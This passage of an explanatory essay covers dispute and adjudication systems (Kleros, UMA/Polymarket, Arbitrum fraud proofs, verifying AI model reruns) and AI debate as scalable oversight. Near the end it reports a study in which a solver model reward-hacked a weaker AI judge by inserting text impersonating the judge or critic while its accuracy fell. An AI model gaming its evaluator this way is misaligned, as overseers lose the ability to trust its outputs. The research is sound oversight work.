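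That calculation assumes the final ruling follows the evidence. Jurors might instead converge on something easier, such as siding with whoever complained, just as the students could match each other's grades by essay length. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture.

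The cost of a jury's ruling depends on how many times it is appealed. At $12 per juror, the first panel costs $36, but a dispute that goes through every panel up to 511 jurors costs about $12,000. If a stake-escalation scheme uses such a jury, the stakes must cover the appeals a liar might force, or other people must be willing to pay for them. Under one of Kleros's funding methods, both sides must put up the fees for an appeal, and if only one does, it wins without another vote. Outsiders can contribute to a side's fees and earn a profit if that side wins. This funding method is itself a stake-escalation scheme, and an honest side that runs out of money can lose before reaching the last panel.

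In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) presents a similar court for the Solana blockchain, with panels that grow from 3 to 31 jurors. Each juror gets one vote, whereas Kleros can draw the same person several times. Schuh advises against using the court for any dispute worth more than the cost of buying a majority of the stakes or bribing jurors, whichever is cheaper. Secret ballots don't prevent bribery, because a juror can prove how she voted by showing a briber the code she used to seal her vote.

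### UMA's security rule

In UMA, everyone who stakes its token can vote, and votes are counted by token. There are no appeals and no random draw of voters. UMA's *DVM 2.0* sets out the rules of the version released in 2023, in which each round of voting lasts 48 hours. Anyone who votes wrongly or not at all loses 0.1% of their stake, which goes to those who voted correctly. A ruling requires votes from the holders of at least five million tokens and agreement from the holders of 65% of staked tokens. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round, and after four such delays voters can have the question deleted.

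The 65% requirement makes a false ruling harder to buy, but it also lets holders of slightly more than 35% block a true one.

UMA decides how much money the vote can protect by comparing the *profit from corruption* with the cost of corruption. The profit is the most an attacker could gain by controlling every answer, and UMA calculates the cost as the price of 51% of the voting tokens. As long as the cost is higher, an attack shouldn't be profitable. If the profit gets too close to the cost, token holders can raise fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should increase the price of the rest.

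Suppose the staked tokens are worth $50 million and everyone votes. Under UMA's rule, they protect up to $25.5 million. But a P + epsilon-style bribe costs far less. If Yes wins with 65% of the vote, the other 35% lose 0.1% of their stakes, and the winners gain about 0.05%. The liar only has to cover that difference of about 0.15% on $17.5 million of tokens, or about $27,000.

UMA's *Known Issues* acknowledges a version of this problem. It finds that a bribe of only twice the normal voting reward can work, even assuming that the token becomes worthless after a false ruling. Each voter has so little influence that she may take the bribe even though everyone loses if the others also take it. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, similarly argues that bribes can work on the people who add blocks to a blockchain, because most of the harm from a successful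 attack falls on others.

UMA proposes that token holders vote for a larger reward whenever somebody offers a bribe. They have good reason to do so if their tokens would otherwise lose their value. But the briber can raise his offer too, and he pays only if he fails. The holders would have to agree on each increase before the 48-hour vote ended.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

UMA's rule imagines an outsider who must buy a majority. The calculation changes when people who already own tokens have also bet on the question. They don't have to buy anything, and they lose only whatever value their tokens lose after a false ruling. With $50 million of staked tokens, that loss depends on how badly customers react:

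| Fall in the token's price | Loss to the holders of 65% |
|---|---|
| 100% | $32.5 million |
| 10% | $3.25 million |
| 1% | $325,000 |

If the fall is 1%, these holders profit from a false ruling whenever their combined bets would gain more than $325,000. A false ruling on an unclear question probably causes only a small fall, because customers can't easily tell a dishonest vote from an honest reading. An honest UMA holder also can't move to a separate branch, as she could in a fork, so her tokens fall by as much as the liars' do.

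A single large holder may also have enough influence to profit from a dishonest vote. Suppose she holds $2.5 million of tokens and would gain $500,000 from a bet if No falsely won. The false ruling would also cut the token's price by 10%, costing her $250,000, so she would come out $250,000 ahead. Voting No and losing would cost her about $2,500. Voting No is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a false ruling by more than about 1 percentage point.

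UMA shares Augur's problem with outside bets, because it counts only the profit from corruption that registered contracts report. It has considered disguising the answers it publishes so that unregistered contracts can't read them, but that wouldn't help with a private bet between two people who can see how Polymarket paid out.

### The record at Polymarket

A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of the company's contracts reach a vote. But disputes are increasing. By the time the Journal published its findings in May 2026, people had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

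In an article that Mint republished, the Journal matched blockchain records of the previous year's UMA votes with Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. The Journal could link at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

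These figures probably understate how many voters have bets, because the matching would miss anyone who keeps their accounts separate. But they don't show how much of the vote those people controlled, whether they voted for their own bets, or whether they changed any result. A wallet can also represent more than one person. UMA.rocks, which votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens, accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes.

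James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to one decision-maker. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes.

A voter known as Scout, whom UMA.rocks had dismissed over allegations of earlier market manipulation, defended betting on disputes while voting on them. He denied manipulating markets and said that voters without bets spend five minutes at most on research. He has a point about effort, since someone with $10,000 of tokens loses only $10 for a wrong vote, which isn't worth an hour's work. But a bet encourages honest research only until the voter places it. After that, the voter has a reason to support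 the side they bet on, whatever they find.

The best-known case is a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Schuh reports that one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome. If UMA's 65% requirement applied, holders of at least another 40% of the staked tokens must have voted the same way. They may have agreed with that actor, or followed along to avoid the penalty, as Buterin feared in 2014.

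In the Strategy market of 2026, people disagreed about what the question meant. According to Crypto Valley Journal, UMA's voters could choose No if the company had to announce its bitcoin sale by the deadline, Yes if the sale alone was enough, or "too early" if the rules were too vague. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that, after the dispute began, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline wouldn't count. Some traders objected that most of the betting came before the note. The price of a Yes bet fell below one cent while the vote was still open.

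In July, two traders sued over the No ruling. Their lawsuit alleges that Polymarket's method of establishing the truth is itself open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026).

A larger dispute in June 2026 was also about wording. Polymarket had a $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran, and the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that the two countries had announced only an interim agreement, and that nine token holders controlled half the voting power that would decide whether that agreement counted.

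Polymarket doesn't always accept UMA's rulings. In 2024 it overrode a vote about whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency and compensated people who had bet on Yes. In August 2025, UMA limited who could propose answers to 37 approved addresses. The limit may prevent careless first answers, but the same token holders still control the final vote.

### What each kind of failure does to earlier rounds

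A bought ruling, an unclear question and a late rule change affect disputers differently, though people often call all three manipulation. Suppose that in each case someone can stake $20 to correct what she thinks is a $10 lie.

If voters with large token holdings have bet on No, she may think there is a 40% chance that they will secure a false ruling. Disputing would then lose her $2 on average, so she doesn't dispute, and the liar wins without a vote. This is most likely in the markets with the most money at stake, where voters have the most to gain by cheating. In smaller markets, the same voters may pose no threat to her.

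**An honest reading of an unclear question.** A potential disputer who is 60% sure that an interim peace agreement doesn't count falls short of the 67% she needs to dispute. Someone who is 60% sure of the opposite won't dispute either, so the first answer stands, whichever it is. If a dispute goes to a vote, the loser may have been as honest and careful as the winner. Taking the loser's stake then discourages people from disputing unclear questions without deterring any lies. Making the token more expensive wouldn't help with this, but writing clearer questions would.

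**A rule changed after the bets.** Suppose she is 90% sure that Yes is right under the published rules, so disputing No should earn her $7 on average. If there is also a 30% chance that the platform will add a note that turns a Yes into a No, her chance of winning falls to 63% and she expects to lose about $1. She does better to wait and see whether the platform adds a note, but the false answer may become final first. Once a note appears and everyone expects the voters to follow it, disputing the answer it supports is unprofitable. The platform is then the final adjudicator in practice, even though token holders still cast the votes.

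Clarifications can help if they arrive before people bet, and Polymarket routinely issues them to prevent disputes. They are most harmful when the platform can choose which side wins after it knows who has bet on what.

A trader can also change the fact that the adjudicator has to report. Хакер's *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026) describes a study of two months of five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin. The researchers found unusually large orders on the Binance exchange just before bets settled, followed by sharp price reversals. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in periods of suspected manipulation, though they couldn't prove intent or show that the same people had placed the orders and the bets. In August 2026, Polymarket announced that it would settle these bets on the average price over 30 seconds instead of the price at a single moment, and would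 use a 60-second average for bets lasting fifteen minutes or four hours. Disputes can't prevent this kind of manipulation, because the price really did move and an honest adjudicator would confirm it.

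## Recomputation as the final ruling

If a claim is the result of a computation, the adjudicator can check it by running the same program on the same input. This requires no judgment, so the error rate can be close to zero. Ethereum can serve as a neutral adjudicator, but running a long program on it would cost far more than most disputes are worth.

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a solution called *refereed delegation* in papers from 2011 and 2013. The two sides narrow down their disagreement until the referee has to run only one step. Teutsch and Reitwießner brought this method to Ethereum in 2017 with Truebit, where a solver and a challenger use it if they disagree about a result. In *Dave* (2024), Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira trace the dispute systems of today's optimistic rollups to refereed delegation.

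### Bisection

Suppose a computation takes 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Daria posts a result and Charlie thinks it is wrong. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, use these two names to describe the game:

1. Both sides accept the same starting state, meaning the contents of the computer's memory before the first step. Daria's claim is a short fingerprint of the final state, which would change if anything in that state changed.
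2. Daria posts the fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. Charlie compares it with his own run. If they match, he disputes the second half. If they don't, he disputes the first half.
4. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left.
5. Daria submits the data Ethereum needs to run that step. She wins if the result matches her claim, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Suppose Daria's run went wrong at step 700 billion.

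| Halving | Daria posts the state after | Charlie's run | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 billion steps | Matches | 550 billion |
| 2 | 825 billion steps | Differs | 275 billion |
| 3 | 687 billion steps | Matches | 137 billion |

After 20 halvings about a million steps are left, after 30 about a thousand, and after 40 only one.

The disputed stretch always starts with a state both sides accept and ends with one they disagree about. Somewhere between them, a single step must lead from an accepted state to a disputed one. Daria can lie about the halfway states too, but that only changes which step this is. If Charlie is the liar, every state Daria posts is correct, so recomputing the last step will confirm her claim whichever halves he picks. Each player also has a limited total time for moves, as in chess, and loses if it runs out.

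Splitting the stretch into more pieces makes the game shorter. With sixteen pieces per round, a trillion-step dispute would take ten rounds. Shoup's *Fraud Proof Protocols* puts the cost of such a dispute at about 0.08 ETH, or $160 at the ETH price he uses. If a ruling in the running example cost $160 instead of $20,000, the losing stakes would cover it by the fifth dispute instead of the twelfth. If the ruling is never wrong and the dispute reaches the last step, any final stake deters a liar with $1 million to gain.

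### Losing on purpose

In the original game, each claim belongs to the player who made it, so an attacker can post the true claim and deliberately lose. Alvarez and colleagues describe how this could have delayed Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup. The attacker backs a false result from one account and the true result from nine others, and each of the nine loses to the first as slowly as possible. Ten accounts could delay the outcome by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only approved participants take part.

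BoLD, which replaced this system in February 2025, requires people to commit to every intermediate state at the start with a single combined hash. Each halfway state must come with a proof that it matches that commitment. Nobody can then misrepresent a true claim, and anyone honest can take over its defence.

### How Arbitrum sets its stakes

People who move money from Arbitrum back to Ethereum must wait about a week, so others have time to dispute the claimed state of the chain. A dispute can hold up every pending withdrawal for another week. Arbitrum estimated the cost of this delay from the $3.4 billion its main chain held in October 2024. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost its owners $3.27 million.

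The 3,600 ETH stake for posting a claim about the chain's state was worth about $9.2 million at the time, nearly three times the cost of the delay. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* listed the same stake in autumn 2026.

Fighting a dispute to the end takes two further stakes, of 555 and 79 ETH. Fingerprinting every step of the computation would take too much work, so the two sides narrow the dispute to one block of transactions, then to a group of steps within it, and then to a single step. They post a new stake each time they move to a finer level. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, cut the total by 43% from an earlier plan, which had three such stakes totalling 1,110 ETH. According to Tally, the proposal also requested 4,234 ETH from Arbitrum's token holders to fund one honest participant who could post a claim and defend it against one challenge.

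Defenders are protected by the differences in size between the three stakes, each of which is about 6.5 to 7 times the next. An attacker who posts many false claims at one level can force defenders to post as many stakes at the next level down, but those stakes are smaller. Including transaction fees, Arbitrum estimates that defenders need $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a first stake of a million ETH.

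Winners get their stakes back but little of the losers' money. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, defenders share 1% of what the attacker forfeits, and the rest goes to a treasury that token holders control. Like burning part of the stakes, this keeps an attacker from backing both sides to delay withdrawals almost for free.

A defender who posts all 4,234 ETH against an attacker who forfeits the same amount earns about 42 ETH, a return of 1%. By the disputer's bound, defending is profitable only if the ruling is wrong less than about 1% of the time. A recomputation can be that accurate, but a jury would struggle to be. People with money on Arbitrum also have a reason to defend it even if they earn nothing.

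The Arbitrum Foundation explains that defenders must keep playing the game after the main dispute ends to prove that their smaller stakes backed true claims. The contract then refunds those stakes, but defenders depend on the foundation to repay their transaction fees and on a vote of token holders to receive the 1%.

### Attackers with more money

An attacker with enough money can still exhaust the funds of BoLD's defenders. If honest people could raise $100 million, the attacker would need about $650 million to outlast them. L2BEAT lists theft by this method among Arbitrum's risks.

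Cartesi's researchers designed Dave to stop an attacker from winning by outspending the defender. However much he spends, he can only delay the correct result. BoLD makes defenders answer every false claim at the same time, whereas Dave runs a tournament in which false claims are also matched against one another, so doubling their number adds little to the defender's work. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* estimates that a defender would need only 7 ETH against an attacker who burned a million.

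Each claim in Dave starts with 21 lives and loses one when its defenders run out of time in a match. The designers assume that an attacker can block other people's transactions for at most a week in total. If the defenders have eight hours of spare time in each match, the attacker could make the true claim lose 20 lives this way but not all 21.

Cartesi's researchers say the million-ETH attack would cause a three-week delay with stakes of 3 ETH. But judging by their table of delays, the standard version would take about 34 days to deal with that many false claims. The three-week figure seems to come from a faster variant that they leave for future work.

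Shoup, who helped design BoLD, argues that the comparison is unfair. Dave uses a cryptographic proof to check a large final step, which removes the need for several levels of dispute, and BoLD could do the same. Suppose an attacker has a budget *T*, each claim needs a stake *B*, and answering a false claim costs *P*. He can post *T*/*B* false claims, so a defender needs

*TP*/*B* + *B*.

The total is smallest when *B* is √(*TP*), where it equals 2√(*TP*). Against an attacker with 3 million ETH, at 1.3 ETH per false claim, the defender needs about 4,000 ETH. That is a much better ratio than BoLD's current one, though the defender still needs far more than Dave requires. But the comparison was fair for the system in use, because Arbitrum was still protecting people's money with the three-level version in autumn 2026.

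Shoup's other objection is that Dave's small stake makes delay cheap. One false claim costs 3 ETH and adds 1.75 days, even if the attacker blocks nobody's transactions. He estimates what this would cost Arbitrum's users at an interest rate of 5%:

| Who is waiting | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| People making withdrawals at the average rate | 1.4 ETH |
| Someone withdrawing 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH |
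| Everyone on the chain | About 200 ETH |

A stake of 3 ETH therefore exceeds the harm on an ordinary day but not when a large withdrawal is pending.

There may be ways to get both a small stake and a short delay. Shoup proposes that once an attacker has posted about ten false claims, defenders stop playing the game and prove the whole result cryptographically. He estimates that this would limit a defender's costs to 1.8 ETH, however many false claims there are. *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) instead lets a defender use winnings from one round to pay for the next. If she fights one opponent, then two, then four, and so on, she can defeat about 1,000 in ten rounds without adding money of her own. But this requires paying winners promptly, which Arbitrum avoids.

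### What can still fail

An exact rule helps only if an attacker can't bribe the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates what this would cost under BoLD, whose challenge period lasts about 50,000 blocks. A defender needs to get at most 60 moves through, so with $12 million she could offer $200,000 per move. To stop her, the attacker would have to match that in 49,941 blocks, which would cost about $10 billion, roughly what the researchers assume he could steal. The defender's budget could be under $1 million if about 20 people had a say in each block, since the attacker would have to bribe them all.

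The program that checks the last step can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *Arbitrum Chains Challenge Protocol v2 Assessment* (2023), a pre-launch audit of BoLD, lists an incorrect state transition in the code for one-step proofs. Code4rena (2024) found a problem with how the system handled stakes after the required amount changed.

A bug causes predictable errors, because the program will give the same wrong ruling every time it runs on the same input. A liar who finds the bug can choose a dispute that triggers it, and no stake will deter him.

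Designers guard against this by letting people overrule the program. Optimism recommends holding winnings for seven days, so that the system's owner can recover money the game has paid to the wrong person. Arbitrum's token holders elect a twelve-person Security Council, and any nine members can change the contracts immediately. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a two-day grace period for the council to intervene after a dispute. According to L2BEAT, the council used its emergency powers in May 2026 to fix a flaw that threatened the chain's governance but put no funds at risk.

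The council is therefore Arbitrum's true final adjudicator. It has no reason to act in an ordinary dispute, and L2BEAT notes that users could still withdraw their money if it disappeared. Because nine members can reverse a result, exploiting a bug is less profitable. But an attacker who can corrupt nine members doesn't need to win the dispute. The cost of corruption is then the smaller of what those nine would accept and what it would cost to exhaust the defenders.

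### Rerunning AI models

Recomputation seems well suited to catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper AI model than the one its customers pay for, but two computers that run the same model correctly can get slightly different results.

Rounding can give honest parties different answers to the same sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 and 0.4, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into pieces and add them in different orders, so their answers differ in the last digits. Ordinary bisection would find the first such difference and punish an honest party.

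One solution is to make different chips add numbers in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) wrote a library of operations that does this on every supported chip for *Verde*, a system from the company Gensyn. In Verde, a customer gives the same task to two or more providers. If they disagree, the referee finds the training step where their results diverge, then the first diverging operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Rerunning that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

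The customer gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their false results. Fixing the order also slows the model. On a high-end chip, running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer, and fine-tuning it took 126% longer. Cryptographic proofs, by comparison, take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. The library worked only on single chips. Arun and colleagues left for later work a referee that could run on Ethereum.

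The other solution is to allow small differences. *TAO* runs each model on 50 inputs and four types of chip to measure how much honest results vary at each operation, then sets the limits at three times these differences. In a dispute, the two sides look for the first part of the model where their results differ by more than the limit, and split it repeatedly until one operation is left.

A mathematical bound on rounding error can settle the clearest cases. If the result falls within that bound but might still be false, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the result is within the tighter measured limits. The system slowed a model of similar size by 0.3%. Finding the disputed operation took the challenger 0.4 to 1.2 times as much work as running the model once.

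The researchers also tried to cheat by making many tiny changes that together altered the model's output. Up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the mathematical bound alone. None of 1,250 attempts per model got past the measured limits, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms. This is good evidence that the measured limits stop the attacks they tried, but somebody may find a better attack.

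False alarms matter because they punish honest providers. The penalty must be larger than

(savings from cheating) / (*d* − *f*),

where *d* is the chance of catching a cheat and *f* is the chance of wrongly penalising an honest provider. If cheating saves $10 and the system catches 5% of cheats, a penalty above $200 is enough when there are no false alarms. With a 4% false alarm rate it must exceed $1,000, and at 5% no penalty works. New chips or software can also push honest results outside the old limits, so someone has to keep measuring.

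In the hardest cases, *TAO* still relies on a vote and assumes that most of the committee is honest. Its payment rules for random audits could weaken that assumption. Members share part of the penalty if they find fraud and receive a fee if they don't. If five members share half of a $1,000 penalty, each gets $100 for a guilty verdict. If they each got only $5 for clearing the provider, they would have a strong reason to convict. But anyone with the model can rerun the operation and check whether the members voted honestly, which is rarely possible after a vote about an ambiguous bet.

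### What a rerun can establish

Rerunning a model can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input and settings, but not that the output is true. Suppose someone asks a model whether Strategy sold any bitcoin by the end of May, and it wrongly answers No. An honest rerun will produce No again, and the adjudicator will correctly rule that the provider ran the right model.

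Participants could make the model itself the final adjudicator by agreeing in advance to accept whatever it answers. Recomputation would then prevent anyone from misreporting the answer, but rulings would be wrong as often as the model is. Anyone with a copy of the model could also run it in advance to predict its mistakes. Before staking his first $10, a liar could privately try hundreds of wordings and choose to post one to which the model gives the false answer he wants.

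## Human experts as the final ruling on AI outputs

Rerunning a model can't show whether a contract it drafted protects the client. Somebody has to judge that, and judging a long document carefully can cost more than the document is worth. AI researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, or how to supervise AI systems reliably when supervisors have little time and may know less than the system. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides which one wins.

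Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs 100 hours to check a contract. The check costs $20,000, the adjudication cost in the running example. If two AI systems argue until they disagree about only one clause, the lawyer might settle it in half an hour for $100. With stakes that double from $10, the losing stakes would cover that fee by the fourth dispute instead of the twelfth.

### Reward instead of money

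Debate has most of the parts of a stake-escalation scheme:

| Stake escalation | AI debate |
|---|---|
| Stake | Training reward, or a deposit from the AI system's owner |
| Dispute round | An exchange of arguments |
| Final adjudicator | A human judge |
| Adjudication cost | The judge's time |

The comparison fails here because the loser in AI training forfeits reward instead of money. Reward is a number that training uses to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. A model can't run out of it, so a rich opponent can't outlast the model. The model also can't decline to stake when a dispute looks unprofitable. Right answers earn more reward on average as long as the judge's error rate is below 50%, as with a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With doubling stakes, honest newcomers drop out once the judge's error rate reaches 33%.

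Expecting a ruling can change how people behave even if the ruling never happens, but a model in training learns from the rewards it receives, so the judge has to rule on many debates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore puts the human rulings in the training stage. After training, the two models still debate, but without a human judge, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw. At that stage the models have nothing to forfeit. Their owner could post a deposit, but losing it would change a model's behaviour only if the owner then retrained or replaced the model.

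### Judging a single step

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, one model writes out every step of its work. Another model flags a step as wrong, and a human checks only that step. This resembles bisection on Arbitrum, except that checking the step may require human judgement, for example about whether a study has a serious flaw.

If everybody would give the same answer to each question, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the work is. If people disagree, the number grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in opinion. When the share of people who would say Yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance that the conclusion is Yes shifts by less than *K* points. *K* is small when the conclusion is an average of many answers, but large when it depends on whether the number of Yes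 answers is odd or even, because changing a single answer then flips the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. They don't have to agree with each other, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

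The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows and isn't a practical guide to how many to collect. With *K* at 1, the protocol as published requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step and guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the whole debate five times and taking the majority would cut the error rate from 40% to about 32%.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more finely, by counting the bits the judge must read. For a calculation with *s* simple operations, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. If there are a trillion operations, the judge reads about 40 bits to learn which one Bob disputes, then three more bits for that operation's two inputs and its output. This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit.

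The judge's errors matter more when the judge rules on only a small part of the work, because a debater chooses that part. Suppose Alice's work has a million correct steps and a human would misjudge 0.01% of them. If Bob can predict which ones, he has 100 steps to choose from and can win every time. A random check would almost never land on one of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. It also requires that people could have checked all of the work, given enough time.

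### Lies that nobody can locate

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so other debate protocols let Alice split a claim into a few sub-claims, then split one of those, and so on. This creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which Alice can split a false claim so that one sub-claim is false but neither debater can tell which one.

For example, computers can quickly tell that a huge number isn't prime, but may be unable to find its factors. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into 100 ranges, and say that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he can only guess which range contains a factor. If only one does, he has a 1% chance of picking it, so even a judge who is never wrong about a range would uphold Alice's false claim 99% of the time.

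*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) responds by changing Bob's job from finding the error to giving a probability for each sub-claim. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. In the prime number example, Bob gives each range a 1% chance of containing the factors. Whichever range Alice picks, he is probably off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing.

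The reward at stake grows in each round, and a human decides the last one. If the reward grows fourfold each round, all the earlier rounds together are worth at most a third of the last. A truthful Alice can therefore recover what she lost to Bob's false estimates once they are checked against either the truth or the human's judgement.

The protocol works only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in their sub-claims, a condition called *ρ-stability*. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε. Suppose a drug claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, an error in one of those 50 overturns it, so ρ is 50.

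If Alice also knows the answers to her sub-claims, and both conditions hold for nearly all questions, then she answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time once training reaches equilibrium. With ρ at 4, three levels of sub-claims and ε at 1%, the conditions must hold for all but about 0.004% of questions, and the guarantee is 95% accuracy. The theorem treats the human's judgement as the truth. The protocol also rejects a true claim if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument.

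The first version of this work, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability. The method still suits only small sets of sub-claims, because the bound on Bob's computation grows at least eightfold with each sub-claim Alice adds.

### Looking for the lie at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same kind of argument more simply in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. She loses if Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive; otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random to pursue. When two thirds of the studies supposedly support a false claim, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim. After three levels the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of reaching a lie. With 99 studies at each level, an exhaustive search would cover 970,299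 claims.

For every individual question, honesty is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This theorem assumes a correct final ruling, whereas Shi and Joo's similar claim for Operator has no final ruling to rely on. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if its only access to the human is through questions and answers. Doing so would require knowing something about how people judge.

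In practice, human errors would add up. If a person judged the end of each of the 190 attempts and wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one attempt 85% of the time. Bob could instead search privately, predicting the human's rulings himself, and present only one claim. But a dishonest Bob could use the same search to find a true claim that the human would reject.

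One way to stop debaters from steering the judge is to use only one AI system and let the checker choose the questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (ICML, 2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In their main protocols, a single model proves its result to the checker, who verifies some of the human judgements it relied on. The result must stay the same if a small share ε of those judgements is wrong, and the number of human judgements needed is then roughly proportional to 1/ε.

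Suppose a result still holds if up to 5% of the judgements behind it are wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, 60 random checks have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. But the tolerance applies only to the judgements the model reports, so it doesn't cover the checker's mistakes. If the person doing the 60 checks disagrees with 1% of the true judgements, an honest model has a 45% chance of failing at least one check.

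*How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. That requirement isn't robust, because one bad clause makes the whole contract wrong. Random checks would probably miss the clause, but an opponent who has read the contract could point straight to it. Random checks therefore suit conclusions with many independent supports, while debate is better at finding a single fatal flaw.

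### How often judges get debates wrong

All these theorems assume a judge who is right about the final claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges are. They ran five experiments with 507 non-experts, on questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for different statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. The table also includes some of the AI judges.

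| Judge | Right before | Right after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. Hearing from a single AI adviser instead of a debate didn't help people.

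An error rate of 42% is far above the 33% limit for doubling stakes, and even the weighted vote's error rate is slightly too high. Experts would presumably do better, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. GPT-5.2's error rate is low enough for honest disputers, but a liar with $1 million to gain would still give up only if the final stake were about $120,000.

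A judge could decline to rule when unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75%, but just 28% of cases still had an answer.

Adding AI judges didn't help much. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and making three copies of the same model reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

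A single error rate can also hide a bias towards accepting a model's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of weak AI judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. In one setting with 120 questions, the judge erred on 8.3% of them, always by accepting a wrong answer. If a fifth of the proposed answers had been wrong, that judge would have accepted about 42% of the wrong ones, which is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to dispute a lie.

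### Training against a judge

These figures come from debaters that weren't training against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when they are. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer, so six votes earned it 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the remaining 0.25. Except in a comparison run, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

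Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). It inserted text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

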